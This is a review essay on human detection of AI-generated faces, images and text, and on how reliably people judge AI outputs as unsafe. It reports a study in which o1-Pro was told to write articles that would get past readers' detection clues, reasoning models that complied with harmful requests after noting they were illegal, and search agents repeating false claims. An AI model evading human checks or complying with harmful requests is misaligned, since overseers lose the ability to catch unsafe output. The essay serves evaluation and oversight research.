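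To separate the explanations, researchers would need to teach some people only the flaws and give others only feedback. A 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues used a similar design. As Gray and colleagues describe it, one group saw labelled AI-made faces, another read advice about flaws, and a third read the advice and received reminders. All three scored around 60%, compared with 51% for people with no training, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment gives no reason to prefer advice to examples, and only weak evidence that either helps.

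Training also made people slower. In the detection task, super-recognisers typically took 2.2 seconds per face without training and 4.3 seconds with it, while controls took 1.6 seconds without it and 3.0 with it. Among trained controls, those who took longer tended to have a higher d′. People who have just been told about odd teeth and hairlines will naturally stop to inspect them. Such training may improve accuracy by replacing a quick judgement of the whole face with something closer to a checklist, so higher accuracy is not evidence that it has trained perceptual judgement.

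### What super-recognisers may be doing differently

Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers do better than controls because they use cues from the face other than flaws such as a bad tooth or a blurred hairline. They think the training adds these flaws as a second source of information. Teaching people about the flaws helped both groups by a similar amount. If super-recognisers had already been looking for such flaws, the training should have helped them less than it helped the controls.

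Work by Dunn and colleagues gives them some support. It reported that super-recognisers are less inclined than other people to base these judgements on how familiar or memorable a face seems. Since AI-made faces tend to seem familiar, a person who ignored familiarity would avoid a common mistake.

The super-recognisers' advantage may not require any special cue. Without training, their d′ in the detection task was almost zero, so they showed no ability to tell AI-made faces from real ones. They beat the controls only because the controls scored below zero, and they may just have been harder to fool. The similar effect of training is also hard to interpret. Super-recognisers gained 0.71 in d′ and controls gained 0.42. That gap could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't prove that the true gains are equal. Even if they are, super-recognisers might have known more about flaws beforehand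 and still gained as much because they were better at applying what they learned.

Greater effort probably doesn't explain why super-recognisers did better. They took longer than the online controls, but about as long as a second control group, volunteers from a face-research database, who did just as badly as the first. An AI laboratory that wants good judges of AI-made portraits might therefore do well to select super-recognisers and then train them. Their talent may not help them judge text.

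### One second or twenty

Neither face experiment controlled how long people looked. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) controlled viewing time in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. On a public website, 50,444 people judged whether pictures of people were photographs or AI-made. The results on viewing time come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people saw a selection from 149 photographs and 450 images made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After each person's first five images, the researchers randomly varied how long the next ones stayed on screen.

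Visitors recognised 72% of AI-made images after seeing them for one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, then levelled off. These figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 at one second, 1.5 at five and 1.65 at twenty, so sensitivity at one second was about 70% of its level at twenty.

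This is good evidence that a glance at an image can be informative, but it doesn't show that the ability came from training. The website gave visitors the right answer after every image, so there was no comparison group without feedback. Visitors called 63% of images AI-made at the start, but this bias shrank after a few images, which suggests that feedback at least adjusted their criterion for calling an image AI-made. They had also found the site themselves, so they may have been keener or more skilled than most people.

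The choice of images also makes a glance look less useful than it would be for ordinary AI-made images. Kamali and colleagues picked the most convincing of more than 3,000 AI-made images, and their picks were harder to recognise than 84% of the uncurated images they later generated from the same prompts. They then left out of the analysis every image that visitors judged correctly more than 90% of the time.

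Some AI-made images take longer to recognise. Visitors did no better than chance on 43% of them after one second, but on only 17% after twenty. For three examples printed in the paper, accuracy rose from 27–44% at one second to 65–82% at twenty. Among the harder images, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time when an object could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a rucksack strap that merged into a jacket. The rise was 11 points each for odd anatomy and an artificial style.

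People may overlook errors in objects because they look at bodies first. When visitors explained their suspicions, 61% of comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned objects or details that made no functional sense. The researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the harder images and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comparison is rough because an AI model sorted the comments, but it suggests that a course should teach people to check straps, buttons and lettering as well as hands.

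A quick look could therefore serve as a first filter. Suppose a person has to check 10,000 images, of which 100 are AI-made. Looking at each for twenty seconds would take about 56 hours. Looking at each for one second, and then for twenty seconds at those that seemed suspicious, would take about 19 hours. But the first look would miss 28 of the 100 AI-made images, many of which probably have flaws that only show up on closer inspection.

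A glance is also much less useful when an image has few places where errors could appear. Gray and colleagues' untrained controls spent 1.6 seconds on a StyleGAN3 portrait and did worse than guessing. Many of the website's images showed whole bodies or groups, where a generator can make more mistakes, and visitors found AI-made portraits the hardest to recognise.

Experience with AI images may not be a substitute for feedback. In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025) showed 36 people 24 images for ten seconds each, and the participants judged 70% correctly. Those with experience of AI graphics were no better than the others at recognising AI-made images, though they made fewer mistakes about real photographs. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

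### Newer images, voices and video

Training people to look for visible flaws can work only while those flaws remain. Gray and colleagues point to two experiments on *morphs*, composite portraits that let two people share one passport. In one, the morphs had blurred hair and jawlines, and people learned to spot them by these flaws. In the other, different researchers removed the obvious flaws and taught people to look for unnaturally smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

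Portraits from newer generators may have even fewer flaws for trainers to show people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* describes an experiment with faces made using ChatGPT. In the first part, untrained people recognised real photographs as real 62% of the time but AI-made images as AI-made only 20% of the time. The 20% is again well below chance, so people may be misreading some sign in these images. Feedback might teach them to read it correctly even if there are no flaws such as bad teeth to point out.

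Voices are likely to need their own training. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) compares the two skills and finds no single ability behind them. Before the face task, participants studied four real and four AI-made faces with labels, then practised on three images with feedback. Everyone received this preparation, so the study doesn't measure how much it helped. Each test face appeared for 2.75 seconds, the average length of the voice recordings. Skill with still portraits may not extend to video either, since Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which super-recognisers were no better than controls at spotting deepfake videos.

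Few of these researchers tested people again after a delay. Gray and colleagues have not yet done so, but they cite a 2024 study by Seabrooke and colleagues. In that study, people with typical ability became much better at recognising AI-made faces and kept the improvement for at least 20 days. The mammogram learners lost most of their gain in about half that time. One possible reason is that flaws in a face are easier to put into words than the texture of breast tissue, and people may remember a rule more easily than an impression.

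## Readers who learned from experience without training

People who use chatbots to write may learn to recognise AI prose without training. An editor who corrects a model's drafts reads many examples of AI writing and knows where each one came from. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five such people who could tell AI-written articles from human ones with few mistakes. Some studies of teachers and ordinary news readers have found almost no such ability. All of this research tests whether readers can tell if AI wrote a text, not whether they can judge if it is safe.

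### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, they gave an AI model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, and asked it to write its own version. The articles averaged about 730 words.

The readers were freelancers who judged the articles in five batches of 60, half of them AI-written. For each article, they decided whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. They read carefully rather than judging at a glance, and completed 8 to 12 articles an hour, or at least five minutes for each.

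The AI articles in the first two batches came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third batch, GPT-4o had paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. The last two batches used o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, first with the ordinary prompt and then with instructions to make the text seem human. Nobody told the readers which answers were right. The table gives each reader's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

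| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised | All 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) | 97% (7%) |
| Reader 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) | 88% (12%) |
| Reader 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) | 59% (2%) |
| Reader 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (6%) |
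| Reader 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (1%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 99% (0%) |

The majority vote was wrong about only one article, o1-Pro's piece on a telescope that might find a hidden planet. Individual readers were right between 79% and 96% of the time, and 91% on average. They rarely made the same mistake, so voting removed almost all their errors.

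Four other readers, who hardly used AI or did not use it for writing, judged only the GPT-4o batch. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.13. Their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5, close to the five successful readers' average of 4.4 on the same articles.

Paraphrasing made little difference to how well the five readers detected AI articles. To humanise the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each reader $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past someone using the guidebook. Four of the five still caught at least 87% of these articles. But they found the task harder, and Reader 1 also flagged 23% of the human articles in that batch as AI-generated.

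Reader 3 was right about 96% of the articles in the first three batches, but then recognised only 5 of o1-Pro's 60 as AI-generated. This reader had learned to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both freely. Without feedback, Reader 3 could not find out that the rule no longer worked. An employer who had tested Reader 3 on the earlier models and then relied on this reader's judgement alone would have missed nearly all of o1-Pro's articles.

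### Did using AI teach them the skill?

The researchers found the first of the five by chance. They had asked five people with varied backgrounds to judge the GPT-4o batch, and one of them, a freelance editor who used AI every day and edited its output, made only two mistakes. They then recruited ten more people who used AI often, had edited its output and worked as writers or editors. Each started with five articles that at most two of the original readers had judged correctly. The five who got at least four right went on to the rest of the batch, and four of them judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly.

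The GPT-4o batch served as the entrance test, so the scores on it overstate the readers' accuracy. The other 240 articles are a fairer measure. On these, the five readers caught an average of 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones, compared with 92.7% and 3.3% on the entrance test. Reader 3 accounted for most of the fall in the share of AI articles caught, so the other four readers' success on the entrance test was not just luck.

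Four of the ten recruits qualified, but a test of five articles is too rough to show how common the skill is among people who write with AI. A reader who judged such difficult articles correctly 70% of the time would still fail nearly half the time, so Russell and colleagues may have turned away some good readers.

It is also unclear whether using AI gave the five their skill. Nobody was randomly assigned to use it, and people with a good ear for style may be more likely to become editors. Four of the ten recruits qualified and none of the four unsuccessful readers came close, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time if the two groups were alike. The unsuccessful readers' backgrounds suggest that neither AI use nor writing experience is enough alone. One used AI daily but worked in finance, while the other three worked with text but had barely used AI. Milička and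 colleagues' finding that frequent users did no better is consistent with this, since they did not ask in their survey whether people used AI for writing.

If using AI did teach these readers the skill, they learned it with feedback. People who edit a model's drafts know that a model wrote them, so every draft is a labelled example. An experiment could test whether use teaches the skill by randomly assigning paid writers to edit either AI or human drafts for several months, then asking both groups to judge the same articles.

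### What the readers noticed

The readers mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. AI articles overused words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including the habit of listing exactly three things, and grammar in 25%. Many explanations concerned qualities that are harder to count, such as originality (24%) and quotations (22%), for example because every expert in the article spoke in the same way. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations, so the percentages are approximate.

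The unsuccessful readers looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the five knew which words AI overused. They also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, when the reverse was true. In *Key features to distinguish between human- and AI-generated texts*, university professors named complex syntax and the absence of language errors among the signs they use. Russell and colleagues' successful readers also associated error-free writing with AI, but a survey of what professors look for can't show how often they are right.

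The five readers did not all rely on the same clues. Only Reader 1 noticed the names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and Reader 5 to whether the quotations sounded natural. These differences probably explain why their errors overlapped so little. They also suggest that having evaluators show one another what they have noticed would be an inexpensive way to help a team.

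The readers could write a paragraph explaining every verdict, which suggests that their skill was not tacit, but some verdicts may have begun as a feeling. Only 2.6% of explanations, about 39, fell into the category for other clues, often intuition or an overall impression. In one, a reader wrote that an article felt slightly artificial but that they could find no clear clue. The task required reasons, so that percentage may understate how often a feeling came first. A reader might sense that an article was AI-written and then search it for a suspicious word, which would seldom be hard to find. Checking how many of the verdicts in the "other" category were right would be a rough test of whether the readers knew more than they could explain.

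One way to test whether a skill is tacit is to have one person follow another's written instructions, and the guidebook allows something closer to that test. Russell and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o and asked the model to classify the articles. With the guidebook, the model's hit rate over all five batches rose from 71% to 76%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 9%. It caught only one of the 30 humanised articles, whereas four of the five people who had supplied the clues caught at least 26.

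This suggests that the readers could do more than they had written down, but the comparison was not a fair test of the guidebook. o1-Pro had used the same guidebook to avoid those clues, and a person might apply it better than GPT-4o did. The readers could also put new clues into words, noting for instance that the humanised articles gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." too often. A better test would have been to give the guidebook to the four unsuccessful readers and test them on new articles. If they had then done nearly as well as the five, most of the skill would have been explicit knowledge.

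### Experience of student writing

Teachers' knowledge of how students write might help them notice when a student didn't write something, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiments in *Do teachers spot AI?*, 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers could not identify ChatGPT's essays among students' essays, and both groups were overconfident. There were some signs that more experienced teachers judged more accurately.

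People who assess academic work have had similar trouble. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that when Fiedler and Döpke tested lecturers on German theses, even experts did only slightly better than chance, and AI text of a professional standard was especially hard to classify. The same review describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers of research on human-computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at judging who had written an abstract.

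Some university teachers have done better. *DEDICAITE*, a randomised study of teachers from all university faculties, cites earlier work in which medical and humanities scholars who knew students' writing could tell it from ChatGPT's about 70% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing, but well below the 91% that Russell and colleagues' five readers averaged. *DEDICAITE*'s own hypothesis was that linguistic features matter more than content in recognising AI-generated texts.

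Teachers may lack the kind of experience that the five readers had, since they seldom learn for certain which essays a chatbot wrote.

### A large study that found no ability

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people cannot reliably recognise AI-written news. Participants read pieces of news text on a website, mostly written by six AI models, including GPT-4o and several small models that anyone can download. They rated each piece on a slider from 0 (certainly a machine) to 100 (certainly a human), and used other sliders to rate how genuine the news seemed and how familiar the topic was.

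The study includes 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. The average ratings of human and AI text differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, which can be read much like d′). No model's texts were reliably easier to recognise than another's.

The main weakness is that AI wrote about 98% of the texts. If the judgements divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text, and the 95% range for *d* would run from about −0.25 to 0.33. That rules out skill close to that of Russell and colleagues' readers, but not the small ability of the untrained Czech readers, whose d′ was about 0.19. The published figures are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues write that each person judged at least five texts, but 1,054 people would then have made at least 5,270 judgements, which is more than the published total.

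Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called the news fake. Loth and colleagues interpret this as learning followed by fatigue. But when nearly every text is AI-written, people become more accurate by answering "machine" more often, so the early rise may reflect a greater readiness to give that answer rather than learning. The later fall is also uncertain. Half of the participants judged 12 texts or fewer, and at least three-quarters stopped by about the 22nd, so the results beyond 30 come from an unusually persistent minority.

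People who said they were familiar with fake news also tended to judge the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Again, they may have been either better at recognising AI text or more suspicious of everything.

### One reader who knew what to look for

A reader may not need long experience if somebody has already worked out what to look for. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) compared the introductions of 76 linguistics papers with introductions that four AI models wrote for the same papers. They used a framework that divides an introduction into three "moves": showing that a topic matters, pointing out a gap in what is known, and presenting the new study. Human authors left out at least one move in 28% of the papers, while the models nearly always included all three. Some human authors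 opened by presenting the new study, but none of the 608 AI introductions did.

A student from outside the project read a guide to the framework and a short summary of these differences, then judged 120 introductions, half of them written by Claude Opus 4.8. The student classified 108 correctly, with six misses and six false alarms (d′ of about 2.6). They cited the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the verdicts and writing style for 15. Their score was the same with and without coloured labels marking the moves, at 54 of 60 each.

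This was closer to checklist judgement than to perceptual judgement, and suggests that a good checklist can be very effective. But the summary described differences that the researchers had measured in the same collection of introductions, so its advice was bound to suit the test. It might have been less useful for another model or field. Only one student took part, and there was no test before the student read the summary, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the summary rather than the student's own ability.

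Half of Claude's introductions were also unusually easy to recognise. Claude had written them with the framework in its prompt, which made their structure more rigid, and the student caught all 30. The student caught 24 of the 30 that Claude had written with an ordinary prompt. With the same false-alarm rate, that gives a d′ of about 2.1, which is probably a better guide to how well the student would recognise text from ordinary users.

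### Why the results differ

Milička and colleagues describe experiments on recognising AI text as "incomparable in almost every aspect", so researchers can only guess why the results differ. Russell and colleagues' study narrows the possible explanations a little. Its unsuccessful readers were right only about 52% of the time, although they read the same long articles as the successful readers, received the same pay and gave their answers in the same form. Long texts and good pay are therefore not enough to make readers accurate. The difference must lie in the readers, though it could be their experience with AI, their talent or both.

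Pooling judgements explains only a small part of the conflict between the results. Voting raised the five readers' accuracy from an average of 91% to 99.7%, but they were already far better than chance individually. Five readers like the unsuccessful ones would have reached only about 55% by voting, if their errors were independent.

Genre is unlikely to explain why Loth and colleagues' participants failed where Russell and colleagues' readers succeeded, since both groups read journalism and text by GPT-4o. The prompts may matter more. Loth and colleagues had the models write as various personas, which might have hidden some of the models' usual habits. The student's success with linguistics papers shows that academic writing can contain usable clues, though it may be harder for most people to judge than journalism.

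Longer texts probably help readers who know what to look for. If every 100 words provided independent evidence, a 700-word article would multiply d′ by √7, or about 2.6. The d′ of the Czech readers who received feedback would then rise from 0.55 on 100-word passages to about 1.5, still below that of any of Russell and colleagues' five readers, whose overall d′ ranged from 2.3 to 3.7. Loth and colleagues do not report how long their texts were. Testing the five readers on short extracts from new articles would show how much their performance depends on length.

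Pay and effort may matter in the same way. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, plus bonuses, and required a written explanation, so readers could not click through without reading. Readers also had a week for each batch and could stop whenever they liked, which should have limited fatigue. None of the studies tested whether skilled readers do worse when they are unpaid or hurried.

The slider could also have hidden some ability to tell AI texts from human ones. Suppose one person rates AI texts at 20 and human texts at 30, while a more trusting person rates them at 70 and 80. Both can tell the two kinds apart perfectly, but their combined ratings give a *d* of only 0.4 because they use different parts of the scale. Loth and colleagues found two such groups of participants, one generally sceptical and one generally trusting. Comparing each participant's own ratings of human and AI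 texts would avoid this problem, but the study used so few human texts that most participants may never have seen one.

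## Judging whether an output is unsafe

A reader who can tell that AI wrote an essay may not be able to tell whether the essay is harmful. Few researchers have tested whether people can learn to recognise unsafe outputs. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) ran the closest test in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They asked people to read a model's reasoning and predict whether the answer that followed would be safe, without showing them the answer.

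### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

The experiment gave harmful requests from standard safety tests to *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. An answer counted as safe if the model refused or gave nothing useful, and unsafe if it complied. The task is hard because the reasoning often contains signs of both refusal and compliance. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then answered it.

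Seven graduate students in computer science, who all worked with language models, judged 60 cases each. Some first received 100 labelled examples to study. The others received only the instructions and an overview of how models refuse, and represented untrained intuition. The F1 scores measure how well the students identified "safe" cases, so someone who always answered "unsafe" would score 0.

| | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' κ |
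|---|---|---|---|
| With 100 examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.290 |
| Without examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.502 |
| Always answering "unsafe", if 75% are unsafe | 0 | 0.75 | – |

In Chan and colleagues' data, up to 75% of the answers were unsafe. If the 60 cases had the same mix, someone who always answered "unsafe" without reading anything would have been right almost as often as the students. The students could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones to some degree. If 15 answers were safe and 45 unsafe, their average scores imply that they flagged about 85% of the unsafe answers and between 42% and 48% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of roughly 1.0 with examples and 1.2 without, similar to what radiologists achieve after seeing a mammogram for half a second. This ability barely shows in their accuracy because even an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.2 would be right only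 about 80% of the time on such a set.

The students who had studied examples did slightly worse, but this is very weak evidence that studying examples hurts performance. One group had at most four members and the other at most three, and the difference in F1 is smaller than the spread within the group without examples. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of more than 0.2 in F1 to a gain of more than 0.1, so the study could easily have missed a useful training effect.

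The students tended to be right and wrong about the same cases. If their errors had been independent, their hit and false-alarm rates would have produced an agreement (κ) of about 0.13 in the group with examples and 0.18 in the group without, but the actual values were more than twice as high. A majority vote would therefore have helped less than it does when errors are independent, particularly in the group without examples, where students agreed most.

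In interviews afterwards, some students said they had relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but found that neither was consistently related to the answer. Relying on these cues could have led several of them to the same mistake. Chan and colleagues think that the students given examples also learned to look for transition phrases that had nothing to do with safety. Different students may have picked up different false patterns from the examples, which would explain why that group agreed less. With so few people, though, the gap in κ could be due to chance.

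Studying labelled examples is also different from practising with feedback. The novices who learned to find tumours in X-rays made a judgement each time and then saw whether it was right. Chan and colleagues' students could read the examples as they liked, and they varied widely in how they used them. One spent more than an hour on them without finding a consistent strategy, while another thought they were intuitive enough and never went back to them. A third compared the task to reading a book and estimated that it would take at least 12 hours to do properly. Nobody limited or recorded how long the students spent on each case, so the results don't show what they could have judged at a glance.

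A more basic problem is that the reasoning may not have contained enough information to predict whether the answer would be safe. Chan and colleagues compared the students with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, condensed them to 50 values, and fitted a weight to each value so that the weighted sum predicted whether the answer would be safe. With the same 100 examples, the probe had a higher F1 than either the students or GPT-4.1, which had read the same text as the students.

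On a larger dataset, the probe's F1 was about 0.5 before the model had written any reasoning and between 0.75 and 0.80 by the end. The probe therefore did nearly as well from the request alone as the students did after reading everything, although the two test sets were different. The text did contain useful information, since a classifier that read only the reasoning reached an F1 of 0.65 on one safety test, compared with 0.74 for the probe. But some of the relevant information was probably missing from the text, so the students could not have learned to see it through practice.

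The answer key may contain errors too, because automated evaluators supplied the labels, and a student who correctly disagreed with an evaluator would have lost marks. Chan and colleagues cite reports that these evaluators correlate strongly with human judgement. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested AI models as safety evaluators and found that they matched human raters only 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. Other researchers have found better agreement when models score single replies for safety, so these figures may understate how well Chan and colleagues' labels match human judgement.

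People may find it easier to judge the text in front of them than to predict what comes next. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two AI models rated the safety of 80 samples of reasoning and final answers. Agreement between the models and the people was similar for reasoning (κ = 0.708) and answers (κ = 0.741). This suggests that reasoning is not unusually hard to rate when the rater only has to decide whether the reasoning itself is unsafe, although agreement does not establish that the ratings were right.

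### Judging with a checklist

Reviewers often agree very closely when researchers tell them exactly what to look for. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that search the web and may repeat what they find on unreliable pages. The researchers knew which fault to expect in each test, such as a false claim about a medicine, and a model wrote a yes-or-no checklist to check the agent's reply for it. Two members of the team independently applied the checklists to 200 replies and agreed on 192 (96%). GPT-4.1-mini, following the same instructions, agreed with one reviewer on 96% of replies and with the other on 98%.

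Most replies were probably unsafe, which makes agreement easier. In the main tests, the three models whose replies the reviewers read gave unsafe replies 85% to 91% of the time. If 87% of the sample was unsafe, the reviewers would have agreed on 77% of replies by chance, and their κ would be about 0.82, still well above what most safety raters achieve.

Dong and colleagues attribute the reviewers' agreement to the checklist, which let them check concrete items instead of speculating about where a risk begins. That is plausible, but they do not report having the same reviewers judge the replies without a checklist. The expected faults may have been obvious enough for two people to agree on anyway. The reviewers had also co-written the paper, so they knew the tests better than an ordinary evaluator would. The work was still slow. One reviewer took about eight hours and the other five, or between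 one and a half and two and a half minutes per reply, and both reported fatigue.

To check for false alarms, Dong and colleagues also had an AI evaluator apply the checklists to 900 replies from an agent that had seen only ordinary search results. It flagged eight, of which seven were too enthusiastic about a product and one contained information invented after a failed search. This suggests that the evaluator seldom flags a sound reply when using the checklists, but the other 892 replies may have had faults that the checklists did not cover.

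Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, report similar agreement for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Two people read the full records of 216 runs and labelled each run safe, unsafe or a technical failure, using criteria written for each case. They agreed on 210 (97%). An AI evaluator matched their shared verdict on 202 of those 210, but that comparison excludes the six disputed runs, which were probably among the hardest.

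In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the office login. The criterion for this case requires the agent to notice, before booking, that it has no list of names and that several logins might fit. Without that criterion, a reviewer might have thought that an agent that simply booked the tickets had given excellent service. The two reviewers agreed so often partly because somebody else had already decided what counted as unsafe.

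Agreement is a little lower when people have to recognise a named type of fault instead of checking details specific to one case. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, pairs of raters decided whether each of 90 replies contained a particular violation. They agreed on 88.9%, with a κ of 0.76. But having a rule does not guarantee agreement. The annotators in *BabelSafe* could see the relevant rule, yet their verdicts on responses differed from the dataset's labels more than a quarter of the time.

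How often annotators agree depends on the question as well as the instructions. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, people scored the same runs from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for the risk of the agent's actions. Pairs of annotators gave the same risk score 91.5% of the time but the same helpfulness score only 49.6% of the time. They may have found risk easier to judge because it depended on what the agent did, while helpfulness depended on what a user would have wanted. But agreement on risk could also be high because risky actions were rare. If 95% of runs deserved a score of 0, two people who each gave 0 to 95% of runs at random would agree on at least 90% of them.

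When the annotators disagreed about risk, their scores usually differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the agreement rate only from 91.5% to 91.7%. The wide gaps suggest that one annotator saw a danger that the other missed or dismissed. A laboratory could learn more from discussing the few disputed runs than from the overall agreement rate.

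### Judging without the policy

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, letting people apply their own idea of safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared OpenAI models trained to refuse unsafe requests with models trained to help as far as safety allowed. They selected 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each request with a reply from each model, in random order and without the models' names. The reviewers scored each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) according to its risk of enabling harm, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

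The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's replies as safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% for o3, an older model. GPT-5 also had half as many replies in the lowest category. An AI grader that did have the policy also rated GPT-5 as safer. The reviewers also rated two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Their average scores were 2.57 and 2.51, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

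On average, then, people without a policy can tell a safer model from a less safe one, but any single verdict on a reply may still be unreliable. Across thousands of ratings, the averages would differ clearly even if each rating were only weakly related to the real risk. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed about a reply. The reviewers may often have disagreed, since expert and crowd verdicts on the DICES conversations differed in about a third of cases.

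How much the reviewers liked a reply may also have influenced their safety scores. They judged GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, and they could see both replies when they scored safety. A reply that seems thoughtful and useful may also seem safer. The researchers could test this by asking some reviewers to score single replies for safety only.

Policy-free ratings are most interesting when they conflict with the policy. If several reviewers call a reply unsafe and the policy-based grader finds no violation, the reviewers may have noticed a danger that the policy omits, or they may simply dislike the topic. Yuan and colleagues compare overall results, not individual conflicts, so their study can't show how often reviewers noticed such a danger. To find out, someone would have to check whether each disputed reply could actually help a person do harm.

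### Overall ratings and separate criteria

None of these safety studies had the same people rate the same replies both freely and with a checklist. Research on essay marking has come closer. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares *holistic* ratings, which give one overall verdict, with *analytic* ratings, which score several criteria separately. It measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the essays, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

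For one set of essays, people's holistic and analytic ratings correlated at 0.656. If there were no ties, the two methods would have put about 83% of pairs of essays in the same order. Switching methods can therefore change which of two essays is rated higher, even when people do both ratings. An AI model's holistic ratings correlated slightly more strongly with people's analytic ratings, at 0.67 to 0.69. This may be because the model used a finer scale, which produces fewer ties, so the result does not show that the model's overall impressions were better than people's.

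Overall scores can also be more consistent than scores on separate criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marked students' written answers in economics and medicine. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, but they agreed better on overall performance. The overall measure is called SUM_SCORE, which suggests that it adds up the criteria. If so, the markers may have agreed better overall only because their disagreements partly cancelled out, with each marker stricter on different criteria, and the result would not show that their overall impressions are reliable.

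These findings are of limited use for safety. A strong argument can make up for an essay's weak introduction, but one dangerous instruction makes a reply unsafe however good the rest is. A single overall rating could hide that instruction, while a checklist question about it would not.

Even a direct comparison could favour the wrong method if it measured only agreement. Suppose that 100 replies are faulty and the checklist covers the fault in 80 of them, while nobody anticipated the faults in the other 20. Reviewers with the checklist catch 90% of the listed faults and 5% of the unlisted ones, which is 72 plus 1, or 73 in total. Reviewers who judge freely catch 70% of both kinds, which is 56 plus 14, or 70 in total. The checklist reviewers would probably agree more with one another. They would also look much more accurate if the answer key came from the same checklist, because the free reviewers'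 14 correct catches of unlisted faults would count as false alarms.

If the two methods missed faults independently, using both would catch about 92 of the 100, though it would also combine their false alarms. Experimenters could test whether real reviewers behave this way by planting known faults in replies and leaving some of them off the checklist. They could then randomly assign reviewers to start with or without the checklist and report hit rates separately for listed and unlisted faults.

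### False and deceptive statements

It is easier to establish whether a statement is true than whether an output is harmful, but people seem to be poor at spotting false statements. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites an experiment in which medical trainees tried to detect *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. They were right 55% of the time overall and 44.2% of the time on complex clinical cases. If half of the statements were false, the trainees did worse than guessing on the complex cases, so convincing errors may have misled them.

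The study's participants, computer engineering students, mostly noticed hallucinations in coding and other technical subjects. They may have recognised those errors because they knew the subjects, or they may have asked more questions about code. Their reports cover only the errors they caught.

Few users claim to detect false statements by intuition. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. People who describe an answer as "simply wrong" are probably comparing it with something they already know. Someone who knows a subject well may still recognise an error immediately, but that judgement seems to depend on their knowledge.

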